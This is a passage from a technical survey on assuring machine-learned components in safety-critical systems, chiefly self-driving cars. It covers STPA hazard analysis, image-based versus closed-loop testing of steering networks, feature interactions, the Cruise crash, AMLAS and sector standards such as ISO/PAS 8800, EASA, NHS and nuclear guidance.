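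The end-to-end and modular systems differed most clearly in irrational safety failures. All four end-to-end systems had them in at least one type of manoeuvre, at rates between 1.7% and 7.3%. Apollo was the only modular system that had them, in 3.9% of its lane-change tests. It was also the only system of either kind with irrational overcaution, in 12.7% of merges.

A second kind of check depends less on the order of difficulty. It compares situations that are logically equivalent because exactly the same manoeuvres are safe in both. LMDrive merged ahead of a car that was 35 metres from the merge point. When the testers added another car 10 metres behind that one, LMDrive waited for both to pass, although the second car did not affect whether the merge was safe. In earlier work, the same group found autopilots that passed a test but failed after the testers rotated the entire scene on the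 map.

Modular design didn't guarantee consistency either. When Apollo started braking at 27.5 metres per second, it needed 26 metres more to stop than it had needed from that same speed in a test that started at 30. Autoware needed 22 metres more. Only LGSVL braked consistently, and none of the eight autopilots accelerated consistently. The modular Carla autopilot crossed a junction safely in one test. When the testers restarted it from a state it had passed through in that run, about a quarter of the way to the conflict point, it accelerated more gently and collided with the approaching car.

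These results come from eight systems in four kinds of simulated manoeuvre, and the testers concentrated on close cases, so the percentages aren't accident rates. The results also don't show that the end-to-end design caused the irrational failures, because the systems differ in other ways. Whatever the cause, if an autopilot can pass a hard test and fail an easier one, testers can't use the hard test as a substitute for the easier ones.

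### Three ways to argue that the car is safe

One option is to keep intermediate outputs and test them, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, the October 2026 research agenda, recommends. The agenda proposes that learned models produce an explicit description of the scene, with objects, positions and uncertainties, and that separate, checkable software plan from it. Engineers can then allocate requirements to the description and find out which part of the system caused an error.

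Testing an end-to-end model through its description of the scene works only if the path planner uses that description. If developers add a pedestrian head to give testers something to measure, the head may report a pedestrian correctly while the planner, which reads the network's features directly, fails to account for the person. Testers would have to change the reported position and check that the planned path changes with it. Developers can make the planner depend on the description by giving it no other input, but it then loses any information the description leaves out, such as a pedestrian's glance towards the road.

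The second option, which both the agenda and Pitale and colleagues favour, is to wrap the model in a safety layer and allocate the requirement to that layer. As with the simplex designs, the layer's guarantee still holds after the model is retrained, but it covers only dangers the layer can detect. A check on physical feasibility will reject a 90-degree turn at motorway speed, but it will accept a smooth, feasible path through a pedestrian the model has missed, unless the layer can detect people itself.

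The third option is to assure only the whole car. The main argument for it is that testing the whole car includes every interaction between its parts. However, this requires a great deal of testing. Li, Sifakis and colleagues cite an estimate that demonstrating an autonomous vehicle's safety statistically would take more than 11 billion miles of driving. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each covering 50,000 miles a year, would need 220 years to drive that far. After an update, developers would also have to show how much of the old evidence still applied, and they couldn't do this by pointing to the parts that hadn't changed.

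Supporters of end-to-end models reply that modular cars are not a safe baseline. Pitale and colleagues list two weaknesses of modular designs, the effort of managing interfaces and the spread of errors between modules. In Tempe, for example, the failure to track the pedestrian arose from the interaction between Uber's separate functions for classifying objects and predicting their paths. Apollo and Autoware, which braked inconsistently, are also modular.

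Joint training can remove some errors of this kind. A detector trained on its own learns to reduce its errors on labelled images, whether or not they matter for driving. When developers train it together with the planner, training also adjusts the detector to reduce errors in the planned path. But if the detector consistently places objects two metres too far away, the planner can learn to allow for it. A new detector that reports distances correctly would then make the same planner brake two metres too early, so developers can no longer replace one part and keep the evidence for the other.

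Developers can decide separately for each requirement which component is responsible for it. A laser-based safety layer can be responsible for stopping the car before large stationary obstacles, while the network remains responsible for stopping at red lights. After every update, testers have to recheck the network's traffic-light output or, if it has no such output, drive the whole car through junctions.

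## Finding failures that appear only in the assembled system

Testing a whole car is slow, so engineers need to know which situations to test. *System-theoretic process analysis* (STPA), developed by Nancy Leveson at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, lets them look for dangerous interactions on paper first. They list the commands that could be dangerous and work out why a controller might issue them even if every part works, whereas other hazard analyses often begin by listing how each part can fail.

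### An accident without a faulty part

Consider an invented car with three components:

- A learned detector reports pedestrians ahead. Its allocated requirement covers distances from 4 to 80 metres, because the bonnet hides small children from the camera at closer range.
- A conventional controller brakes when the detector reports a pedestrian. It must release the brakes within half a second of the last report, so that the car does not block traffic after the person has left.
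- A cruise control returns the car to its set speed once the brakes release.

In the first of STPA's four steps, engineers name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. Here the loss is an injured pedestrian, and the hazard is the car moving towards a person within its stopping distance.

They then draw the control structure, which shows where each controller sends commands and what information it gets back. For each controller, they write down its *process model*, the representation of the world it uses to choose commands. This controller's process model has two states, "pedestrian ahead" and "road clear".

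In the third step, they go through every command and ask when it would be unsafe. STPA provides four prompts, applied here to the braking command:

| How the command can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give it | The car does not brake for a child 30 metres ahead |
| The controller gives it when it should not | The car brakes hard for a shadow, with a lorry close behind |
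| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The car brakes when it can no longer stop in time |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The car releases the brakes with a child still in front of it |

The fourth step is to work out how each unsafe command could arise. For the last row, suppose a child runs into the road and freezes. The detector reports the child at 40 metres, and the car stops 3 metres away. The bonnet hides the child from the detector, so the detector stops reporting the child. Half a second later the controller releases the brakes, the cruise control accelerates, and the car hits the child.

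The detector found the child at every distance its requirement covers. The controller released the brakes on time, and the cruise control met its specification. No test of a single part would expose the problem, because the detector's test images start at 4 metres and the controller's tests don't use a camera.

The mistake is in the process model, which treats "no report" as "no pedestrian". Retraining the detector can't correct this because the child is not in the image. The engineers need a new requirement that, after an emergency stop, the car must hold the brakes until the driver presses the accelerator or a short-range sensor confirms that the space ahead is empty.

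A contract would have exposed the same gap if the controller's developers had written down the assumption that the detector reports every pedestrian in front of the car. STPA is useful mainly because it makes engineers look for assumptions that nobody has written down.

STPA requires knowledge of the whole control structure, which is hard to get when a supplier builds the detector and a carmaker builds the controller. *Accelerating DevSafeOps for Autonomous Driving via Generative-AI and Synthetic Data* (Nouri, 2026), a thesis supported by Volvo Cars, adapts STPA for development shared by several companies.

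### Leveson's argument and the missing failure rate

Leveson argues that safety is an emergent property of a system. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) applies her argument to AI. Engineers check a component against a specification, under conditions they have thought of in advance. Accidents arise from interactions between components, and between components and people, and can happen even if every component meets its specification. Good results for a component are therefore necessary but not enough to show that the system is safe.

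Kroll and colleagues also object to the common practice of estimating risk by multiplying the failure probabilities of individual parts and ignoring the product because it is small. In the braking example, the car would hit the child even if every part had a failure probability of zero.

In one of their cases, engineers carried over evidence from another system. Boeing told regulators that a new subsystem in its 737 MAX-8 airliner had already performed well in a military tanker, the KC-46. But the MAX-8 version had important differences that pilots did not know about, and two fatal crashes followed.

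Kroll and colleagues call a property emergent if it is simple to describe for the whole system but unnecessarily complicated to describe for its components. Calling safety emergent in this sense leaves room for separate assurance. Once someone has thought of the child behind the bonnet, engineers can write a component requirement that prevents the accident, but they can't expect component tests to reveal such cases.

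A common objection to STPA is that it lists scenarios without estimating how often each will occur. Engineers therefore can't compare the result with a limit such as 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, and they have little basis for deciding which of several hundred scenarios to deal with first.

*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) takes a quantitative approach, modelling a drive as a series of moves between eight states. Each state combines the type of road (intersection or open road), the speed (above or below 15 metres per second) and whether a hazard requires the car to brake. In the four states with a hazard, the perception system may detect it in time, detect it late or overlook it. The driving software can also respond wrongly to a detected hazard. The paper uses recordings of human drivers to estimate how often cars move between the eight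 states. At high speed on an open road, an overlooked hazard lasts 0.8 seconds on average before the system detects it or an accident happens.

Engineers can use such a model to calculate how much a better detector would reduce accidents, and compare the total accident rate with a target. Popov and colleagues give 10⁻⁵ accidents per hour as the rate a car would have to stay below to match the average driver in Germany. But the model counts only accidents that begin with a hazard for which the car should slow down. It has no path for a stationary car that sets off towards a hidden child, so the calculated rate excludes this accident. The two methods are therefore more useful together, because engineers can find the missing path with STPA, add it to the model and estimate its frequency from tests.

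### Steering networks on stored images and at the wheel

Some interactions depend on fine details of a network's behaviour that no analyst can predict, so engineers have to test for them. In a closed-loop test, the component's outputs affect its next inputs. *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2019) examined whether tests on stored images, which take fewer resources to run, find the same failures as closed-loop tests. *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021) extended the comparison.

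The study used publicly available networks that steer a car from camera images, and ran two tests for each simulated scenario. In the image test, the simulator recorded a drive along the correct path, and the network predicted the steering angle for every image. The network passed if its average error was below 2.5 degrees. In the closed-loop test, the network steered the simulated car and passed if the car stayed within about one metre of the lane centre.

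The 2019 study tested two networks, Autumn and Chauffeur, in 50 scenarios. The verdicts differed in 44% of scenarios for Autumn and 34% for Chauffeur. In every one of these, the network passed the image test and failed when it steered. The 2021 study added a third network, Komanda, and used 90 scenarios:

| Result | Autumn | Chauffeur | Komanda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed both tests | 13 | 18 | 13 |
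| Passed the image test, failed at the wheel | 40 | 57 | 53 |
| Failed the image test, passed at the wheel | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Failed both tests | 36 | 15 | 23 |

Across the three networks, the car strayed too far in 224 of 270 drives (83%). Among the 194 drives for which the network had passed the image test, the car strayed in 150 (77%), so a pass made failure only slightly less likely. Among the 76 drives for which the network had failed the test, the car strayed in 74 (97%). In this experiment, the image test was therefore useful mainly for rejecting networks.

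These percentages don't apply to current cars. The networks were trained on a small dataset, and the test footage from the same source showed only sunny weather, whereas the simulated scenarios included rain, snow and fog. The image test may also have been too lenient. Ul Haq and colleagues set the error limit at 2.5 degrees because a car travelling 2.5 degrees off course at 30 km/h drifts one metre in 2.7 seconds. If the error is instead in the angle of the front wheels, the car follows a curve, and a car with 2.7 metres between its axles would drift about four metres in the same time. Ul Haq and colleagues report that halving the limit changes the counts but not the conclusion that image tests are too optimistic.

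They also looked for conditions, such as straight roads or certain weather, in which the quicker test could replace the slower one. After more than 700 scenarios and about 350 hours of simulation, no condition predicted agreement between the tests with more than 71% accuracy. The best predictor, found for Chauffeur, was a straight road with a paved surface beside it. Autumn's results on the two tests disagreed 95% of the time on curved roads.

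### Why small errors grow

In one of these drives, the network's error stayed below 1 degree on every stored image, yet the car ended up more than 1.5 metres from the lane centre. A short calculation shows how this can happen. If the front wheels are off by a constant small angle δ (in radians), a car with speed v and distance L between its axles drifts sideways by

v²δt² / 2L

in t seconds. At 30 km/h, with L again 2.7 metres, an error of half a degree takes the car one metre off course in three seconds. That is a fifth of the error that the image test allowed.

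A good driver makes errors of this size all the time and corrects them. A network's errors therefore accumulate if it doesn't steer back when the car is off-centre. A recording of good driving contains few images taken from off-centre positions. Each image was also taken from where the recorded driver had steered the car, regardless of how the network responded to the previous image.

The test on recordings measures the network's average error in the situations that the recorded driver reached, but safety depends on its error in the situations that the network reaches when it drives. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, gives this as a main reason why the two kinds of test disagree for models that plan a path. More recordings of the same kind make the average more precise but don't correct this mismatch.

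The difference can be large. Suppose a network makes a serious error on a fraction ε of stored images, and a drive consists of T images. A tester who relies on the stored images will expect εT errors. When the network steers, its first error may take the car to an unfamiliar position, where it could be wrong on every later image too. In this worst case, the expected number of errors is at most

ε(T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2

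A ten-second drive at 20 images per second produces 200 images. If the component makes an error on 1 image in 1,000, the tester expects 0.2 errors during the drive, but there could be about 20.

Testers can reduce this gap by letting the network drive in a simulator, saving the images it receives and labelling them with the steering angle that would return the car to its path. They have to repeat this after every change that affects where the car goes, such as retraining the network or replacing the controller (as in the cruise-control experiments of Miao and colleagues).

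### A replication that found more agreement

In *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems* (2023), Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella repeated the 2019 comparison and reached a different conclusion. They objected that Ul Haq and colleagues had averaged the error over the whole drive. If a network is wrong by 1 degree for 57 seconds and 10 degrees for the last three, the average is 1.45 degrees, and the network passes even though it has steered off the road. They also pointed out that the correct steering angles came from an autopilot that followed a different path and therefore received different images.

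Stocco and colleagues examined only the images just before each failure. They matched every image with the most similar one in the training data and used the training image's label as the correct answer. With these changes, large errors on images corresponded closely to driving failures in a simulator and with a small radio-controlled car. They could see the errors accumulate in most sequences that led to a failure.

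This is a convincing criticism of averaging, and it suggests that the failures were visible in the network's individual outputs. But testers can't know which images come just before a failure until the car has failed in a closed-loop test. The replication therefore shows how to diagnose a failure from images, but not that a dataset recorded by someone else would have predicted it.

Better measures can also narrow the gap. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results for driving models that plan a path. The traditional measure is the distance between the planned path and the one a human drove. Among seven models, it had no significant relation to the score in closed-loop simulation. The paper gives a rank correlation of −0.36, although its printed numbers yield −0.14. A newer measure, which checks planned paths in recorded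 scenes for collisions, departures from the road and lack of progress, had a correlation of 0.90 with the closed-loop score among eight models.

Eight models is a small sample, and a closed-loop score does not necessarily measure safety. The simulator halves the score when the car hits a pedestrian. Under one of its two scoring protocols, it also cuts the score by 30% each time the car drives too slowly, so two spells of slow driving lower the score slightly more than hitting a pedestrian does. The collision measure on recorded scenes also correlated less strongly with the closed-loop score (0.45) than the progress measure did (0.83). For a safety case, engineers should report collisions in closed-loop tests separately from the total score.

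### Functions that send conflicting commands

A *feature interaction* occurs when one function changes the behaviour of another. It is dangerous if functions that are safe alone send conflicting commands to the same brakes or steering. Suppose a pedestrian-avoidance function commands full braking, and a moment later a speed-limit function commands gentle braking because the car has passed a sign. If the software that combines the commands always applies the latest one, it replaces full braking with gentle braking, and the car hits the pedestrian even though each function issued the right command for its own purpose.

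Engineers can start looking for such conflicts by listing all functions that control the same part of the car, and all functions that change what another function measures. Ten functions form 45 pairs, which engineers can review by hand. But a dangerous conflict may appear only with a particular combination of speed, distance and sequence of events, and there are too many combinations to test them all.

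In *search-based testing*, a program looks for these combinations. It simulates a set of scenarios, calculates how close each came to an accident, keeps the most dangerous ones, varies them slightly and repeats. Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues applied this method in *Testing Autonomous Cars for Feature Interaction Failures using Many-Objective Search* (2018) to two versions of an industrial self-driving system, whose functions included cruise control, emergency braking, pedestrian protection and traffic-sign recognition. Their search looked for near-collisions and for moments when one function's command unsafely overrode another's. It found more than twice as many interaction failures as searches that aimed only for accidents or only for coverage of the software. Engineers who knew the system confirmed that these were real faults, which they had not found by analysing the functions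 and their requirements.

Conflicts can also arise between vehicles. Testers usually place one automated car among vehicles that follow a script. *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) searches for simple scenarios in which several automated cars react to one another, and reports dangerous situations that existing approaches overlook. For example, two cars that each wait for the other to move could pass every test with scripted traffic.

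More elaborate searches are not always better. *Reinforcement learning for online testing of autonomous driving systems* (2024) found that reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which changes make a scenario more dangerous, did no better than choosing scenarios at random. The paper replicated an earlier study in which reinforcement learning had outperformed other ways of generating closed-loop driving tests. Testers should therefore compare a directed search with a random one given the same simulation time. They also can't use the share of failures in a directed search as an accident rate, because the search favors dangerous scenarios.

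### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On the night of 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. It braked but hit her, and stopped with her underneath. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h.

Cruise commissioned an investigation from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which published its report in January 2024 with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. According to the analysis, the software misclassified the collision as a side impact, after which it was designed to move the car out of the traffic lane. One of the car's side cameras showed the woman's legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them, but it did not classify or track her after the impact.

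The requirement to pull over is reasonable because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash, and clearing the road is usually safest after a minor bump. But pulling over is dangerous when a person is under the car. In STPA terms, the command belongs in the table's second row, for commands the controller gives when it should not. The controller gave it because its process model was wrong.

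Unlike the invented braking example, this accident involved a component error, because the car misjudged the collision. A more accurate collision detector would have made the accident less likely. But engineers also decided how the car would respond to that judgment, and since no detector is always right, they should have considered what would happen if it was wrong. Staying in the lane after a side collision may block traffic, but driving on after a frontal collision with a pedestrian may kill someone. A safer rule would require positive evidence that nobody is near or under the car before it moves. In November 2023, Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles to change how the vehicles respond after a collision.

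A test of the collision detector alone would have recorded one wrong classification. Testers would have had to simulate the whole sequence, including the second after the car stopped, to discover what that error could lead to. Many simulated tests end at the moment of impact because the car has already failed. Tests of a driverless car need to continue until the car is in a safe state.

### Integration testing in AMLAS

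AMLAS deals with the assembled system in its sixth and last stage, which Paterson and colleagues divide into four activities:

1. Engineers write a log of *deployment assumptions*, such as the type of camera, the computer that will run the model, the software libraries and the inputs they expect in use.
2. They check that the real hardware and software match the log. If something differs, they have to show that the system safety requirements still hold.
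3. They connect the component to its sensors and to the software that uses its output, and carry out a test plan that states the expected results and why the tests are sufficient.
4. They write the argument that the deployed component satisfies its allocated requirements, supported by the test results and by a plan for monitoring the component in use.

They have to repeat these activities whenever they update the component. In the stop-sign example, the developers train the detector with one software library, but the car's computer needs a smaller version of the detector, which stores the network's weights less precisely. The developers therefore rerun the verification tests on the car's computer to check that this version still satisfies SR1, SR2 and SR3.

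Such a test can show that the detector has become slower or less accurate, but it still uses stored images. If the detector's output affects what the camera records next, the rerun will miss that effect, as the original test did. Paterson and colleagues explicitly leave system-level testing and safety assessment to other guidance, such as SACE. An assessor who sees "integration test" in an AMLAS safety case should therefore ask whether the car moved in response to the detector's output. If it didn't, the system's safety case must include a closed-loop test elsewhere.

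Monitoring in use has two parts. *Online monitoring* checks during operation whether the component meets its requirements, and triggers a fallback if it doesn't. *Offline monitoring* is a periodic review of whether those requirements are still the right ones. The prostate-cancer system, which is in clinical trials and clinical use, shows why both are necessary. It marked too little tissue in samples it classified correctly, so a pathologist who relied on the markings might underestimate the extent of the disease. An online monitor that checked only the classification would miss this. Offline monitoring is meant to catch such gaps in the requirements.

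### Tracing a failure to its source

When an assembled system fails, its developers may be tempted to retrain the component whose output looks wrong. This is the right response only if the component is at fault. If the system has violated its safety requirement S, at least one link is broken in the argument that leads to S from G (the component's requirement) and A (the assumptions about the rest):

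| What the recordings show | Type of fault | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The component violated G although A held | Component defect | Change the data, the training or the model |
| A was false | Missing or broken guarantee | Make another component responsible for A, or restrict the operating conditions |
| G and A both held | Allocation error | Correct the hazard analysis and the requirements |

To determine whether a car's detector missed a pedestrian or its controller failed to respond to the detection, engineers need time-stamped recordings of what each component received and sent, along with the software versions. They can't tell from the final braking commands alone.

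G is harder to check when it is a probability. SR1 allows the stop-sign detector to miss signs in 5% of frames, so a few missed frames before a crash don't violate it, and the engineers have to look for similar encounters. A detector that regularly misses signs with stickers can still meet SR1, in which case the requirement is too weak. This is an allocation error, even though retraining the detector with more images of stickers may be part of the repair.

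Engineers can settle many doubtful cases in simulation by reproducing the failure and rerunning it with the component's outputs replaced by correct ones. If the accident still happens, the component could not have prevented it. SMIRK's two collisions were of this kind, since the car recognised both pedestrians immediately. So was the accident with the child behind the bonnet, because a detector that was right about every image would still detect nobody.

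If the accident no longer happens when the component's outputs are correct, the engineers should rerun the system with outputs that are wrong but still within the component's requirement. If the accident returns, the requirement permits it, and a new model that meets the same requirement could cause it again. In the Cruise case, a correct judgment of the collision would probably have kept the car stationary. Whether the requirement was also at fault depends on how many wrong judgments it allowed.

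For these runs, the engineers need a simulator that generates new images and lets other road users react. Replaying the recorded images is not enough, because once a changed output makes the car brake earlier, the later images no longer match the car's position.

When engineers find an allocation error, they have to return to the hazard analysis and check every component whose requirements came from it. The correction can cause a new conflict. For example, if a braking controller now has to hold the brakes until the space ahead is empty, a plastic bag in front of the short-range sensor could leave the car standing in a motorway lane.

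## What standards and assessors ask of a separately assured component

Under the main guidance for cars, aircraft, medicine and nuclear power, developers may collect evidence about a learned component on its own, but that evidence is not enough to put the whole system into service. Someone also has to confirm that the component's requirements and assumptions fit the finished system. The sectors differ in who does this and in how developed their rules are.

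### Cars

ISO/PAS 8800 (ISO, 2024), the main document for learned components in cars, sets out how to develop artificial intelligence for road vehicles. It is a "publicly available specification", which ISO can issue faster than a full standard but must review within three years.

Engineers derive the component's allocated requirements using two older standards, ISO 26262 for hazards caused by malfunctions and ISO 21448 (2022) for hazards that arise when nothing is broken. If low sun hides a pedestrian from a working camera, ISO 21448 calls the camera's weakness a *functional insufficiency* and the low sun a *triggering condition*. Engineers sort driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. They address known hazardous scenarios by changing the design or restricting the system's use, and search for unknown ones until the remaining risk is acceptable.

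Most of a trained network's errors fall under ISO 21448, because a network that misses a pedestrian is usually running as its developers built it. A supplier that presents only evidence for ISO 26262 may have shown that the computer and its code are sound, but not that the network detects pedestrians.

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), published by the British Standards Institution, applies the specification to the stop-sign detector with requirements SR1 to SR3. Under ISO/PAS 8800, developers must trace each refined requirement to an allocated requirement, an assumption, a critical scenario or a possible cause of errors. They must also justify their claim that the refined requirements are sufficient. If the component does not fully conform, or conforms only for some of its possible inputs, they must report this to the engineers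 responsible for the vehicle.

For example, the detector meets its target only up to a certain level of simulated fog. If the car may encounter thicker fog, its developers can improve the data or the design, or renegotiate the requirement so that the car does not drive in fog that thick. If they renegotiate, the car needs a way to recognise when the fog is too thick. The software that prepares the images could do this by rejecting unsuitable ones and triggering a safe stop. The detector's limit then creates a new requirement for another part of the car, and that part must be tested too.

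The use case also contains several problems that an assessor should notice:

- SR2 states that where no sign exists, the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". The intended meaning is presumably that it stays silent in more than 99% of frames. Read literally, the sentence permits a false stop sign in 99% of frames.
- The detector is for British roads, but the images come from Germany. Hawkins removes German signs that don't apply in Britain, but this does not add British signs that are missing. Germans also drive on the right, so most roadside signs appear on the opposite side of the image.
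- A different camera recorded the images. Hawkins calls its performance comparable to that of the car's camera, but gives no measurements.
- The use case ends with tests of the component. ISO/PAS 8800 also requires developers to confirm that the allocated requirements hold once the component is in the vehicle.

Hawkins points out that the use case omits some of the specification's requirements, so a supplier who used it as a template would have to add the missing steps.

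### Components developed before the car exists

A supplier often develops a detector before any carmaker has ordered it. ISO 26262 calls such a product a *safety element out of context*. The supplier has no hazard analysis for a particular vehicle, so it assumes what the vehicle will require, develops the component to meet those requirements, and hands over the list of assumptions with the product. The carmaker then has to check each assumption against the real vehicle. If one does not match, either the engineers show that the difference is harmless, the carmaker changes the vehicle, or the supplier changes the component.

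Suppose the supplier designed the stop-sign detector, which has a range of 80 metres, for a top speed of 70 km/h, but the carmaker wants the car to drive at 80 km/h. At that speed, the range is too short for comfortable braking. The carmaker can limit the car to 70 km/h or have it brake harder, at 4 m/s², which shortens the stopping distance to 62 metres but makes a rear-end collision more likely. Otherwise, the supplier has to extend the detector's range and test it again.

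Most assumptions about conventional electronics concern voltages, data formats and response times. A learned component also needs assumptions about its data, including the type of camera, its height and angle, the countries covered, and the mix of weather and traffic. If a carmaker mounts the camera on the roof instead of behind the windscreen, the detector still receives images in the correct format, but the supplier's test results may no longer apply.

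### Aircraft

Aviation authorities have long approved some equipment separately from the aircraft. A manufacturer can get approval for an instrument that meets a published minimum standard, but that approval does not cover installation. The installer has to show that the instrument is safe in the particular aircraft.

The rules for learned components are unfinished. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) started with a concept paper, *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, on systems that assist people or work alongside them. Under the terms of reference for EASA's rulemaking, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, this paper is the basis for new specifications. EASA opened a consultation on its first proposal in November 2025. According to *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025), the agency planned a second proposal for 2026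 to bring the first proposal's general framework into the regulations for each area of aviation. As of early October 2026, EASA appears not to have made a final decision on the first proposal.

In a paper for national aviation authorities, EASA says developers have to show that the system performs its function safely within a declared operational domain, and that their evidence must include "a clear link to the aviation safety assessment". The paper also advises authorities to consider assurance together with the framework's other themes instead of treating each as a separate checklist. A detector's test report would therefore be incomplete if it did not identify the hazard that the tested requirement controls.

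Manufacturers are also waiting for a joint standard, which the American body SAE International calls ARP6983 and its European counterpart EUROCAE calls ED-324. The two bodies formed a joint committee in 2019. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), slides for a meeting with the US aviation regulator, gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, a page about the working group, gave the end of 2026. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited public comments on a draft from August to mid-September 2025. The standard does not appear to have been published yet. If a supplier claims to follow ED-324, an assessor should ask for the date of the draft and what the supplier will do if the final text differs.

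### Medicine

NHS Digital's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning*, dated 2 February 2023, adapts AMLAS to the English health service. It treats a component's safety as meaningful only in the context of the system, which in a hospital includes clinicians, information and the patient's path through treatment.

The guidance recommends involving clinicians from the hazard analysis onwards, because engineers and safety specialists are unlikely to identify all the hazards correctly and in time by themselves. Clinicians should also help to check the data and test the integrated system. They can point out, for instance, that a model with a high average score may still perform badly on rare conditions. If one patient in a thousand has a particular disease, a model that never detects it can still be 99.9% accurate.

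The manufacturer and the hospital have to divide responsibility for integration, monitoring and changes, but the guidance does not prescribe one division for all cases. Under the guidance, any manufacturer that says it can integrate and monitor a model without the hospital's help should provide clear evidence. England's clinical risk management standards have long required separate safety cases from the manufacturer (DCB0129) and from the organisation that uses the product (DCB0160).

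Suppose a hospital replaces its scanner, and a model that detects strokes in brain scans begins to miss small ones because the new images have a different contrast. The hospital may not know that the new scanner affects the model, and the model's manufacturer, which knows which scanners the training data came from, hasn't been told about the replacement. They therefore need an agreement that lists the changes the hospital must report, names the person who can suspend the model, and states how clinicians will work without it.

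NHS Digital also wants manufacturers to write a safety requirement for *data drift*, a growing difference between the training data and the data in use. When the model receives unfamiliar data, it should either still make predictions or give a safety warning. Making predictions is safe only if they are still reliable, so an assessor should ask how the manufacturer tested them on unfamiliar scans.

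### Nuclear power

The most sceptical assessment comes from the nuclear sector. The safety consultancy Adelard wrote *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) as non-binding advice for the UK Office for Nuclear Regulation. Adelard considers it very unlikely that anyone can build enough confidence in an AI component alone, so any justification has to focus mainly on the wider system.

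The UK nuclear sector expects evidence that developers of a computer-based safety system followed excellent practice throughout, and that independent specialists tested the result thoroughly. Adelard finds both kinds of evidence harder to obtain for a trained model. Good practice is not yet settled, and following it removes errors less reliably than in conventional software. Independent specialists are largely limited to feeding in inputs and checking outputs, and correct answers on two similar images do not guarantee a correct answer on an image between them.

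According to Adelard, a safety case can instead make one or more of three claims:

- No output of the component can cause a hazard, for instance because a mechanical stop prevents a valve from opening too far.
- The component could cause a hazard, but another part or a person detects the error in time.
- The component introduces some risk but removes a greater one, and the remaining risk is as low as reasonably practicable, the test that UK nuclear operators have to meet.

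The first claim is the easiest to check, but Adelard points out that a random number generator behind the same mechanical stop would be equally harmless. The operator still has to show that the learned component is better than a conventional alternative. The second claim is difficult to support because an automatic monitor can usually check only whether an output is plausible or within limits. If conventional software could always work out the correct output, nobody would need the learned component.

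Adelard's argument is convincing for functions that are allowed to fail only extremely rarely, but too pessimistic for modest targets. For the detector of No Entry signs on taxiways, 15,000 successful approaches would be enough evidence even if nobody understood the network. But that evidence would apply only to the tested version, in the mix of conditions the tests covered.

### Work across sectors

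The ISO/IEC report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) distinguishes three uses of AI, which call for different evidence. When a network forms part of a safety function, as SMIRK's detector does, the network must meet part of the safety requirement. When a conventional function protects equipment controlled by AI, as in a simplex architecture, the conventional function must meet the requirement. When engineers use AI as a tool to develop a safety function, they can check its output before anyone relies on it.

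This document is a technical report, so it contains guidance but no requirements that a product could conform to. A more detailed specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is still in preparation. A draft of its collection of examples, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, was open for comment until April 2026.

### What to reassess after a change

When engineers change conventional software, they work out which parts the change can affect and retest those, but they can't do this reliably for a trained network. Adelard notes that even the order of the training data can significantly affect the model, so almost any change to the training is likely to require complete revalidation. An exception is a shared network in which developers retrain one head and can show that the outputs of the other heads are identical.

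| What changed | What may remain valid | What engineers have to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| The model, its training data or the training process | The hazard analysis and the requirement, unless the new model makes new kinds of errors | All tests of the component, the comparison with the old version, and closed-loop tests |
| A neighbouring component, such as the tracker or controller | Scores on stored images, if the detector's inputs and required outputs are unchanged | The calculation behind the requirement, the check of its assumptions, and closed-loop tests |
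| The camera or its position | Most of the hazard analysis | The check that the data represent the camera's images, the component tests, and closed-loop tests |
| The operational design domain | Evidence from conditions that also occur in the new domain | The hazard analysis, the requirement, the choice of data, and all tests that depend on them |

With a contract, engineers can avoid verifying the planner again after a change to the detector, but developers still have to test the whole detector, even if they retrained it only to recognise one new kind of vehicle.

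The operating domain can also change without anyone extending it. Suppose a detector misses 1% of pedestrians in dry weather and 10% in rain, and may miss at most 3% overall. If 10% of encounters take place in rain, it misses 1.9% and meets the limit. If the same car moves to a region where 40% of encounters take place in rain, it misses 4.6% and exceeds the limit, even though its software is unchanged and rain was always part of its domain. Adelard therefore wants the description of the operating environment to include how often each kind of input occurs, as well as the limits on the inputs.

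Some changes happen gradually, as when sensors wear out or new variants of a disease appear. No software release prompts a review of the safety case then, so the developers need to define a trigger for one in advance, such as a rise in the number of images that a monitor rejects or in the number of diagnoses that clinicians correct.

### An assessor's questions

The following questions apply in any of these sectors. They are in this order because a good answer to one is of little use if an earlier one was answered badly.

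| Question | Document that should answer it | Sign of a bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| Where did the requirement come from? | The system's hazard analysis, with the calculation that leads from it to the component's target | The target comes from another product, or from the score that the model had already reached |
| What does it assume about the rest of the system? | The component's contract or list of assumptions | The list covers data formats and timing but not the camera, the weather or the decision rule |
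| Who confirmed the assumptions? | A dated check by the integrator against the real system | Only the supplier confirmed them, or the check concerns an earlier version |
| Which failures can the component share with its backup? | The analysis of dependent failures | Different suppliers or architectures are the only evidence of independence |
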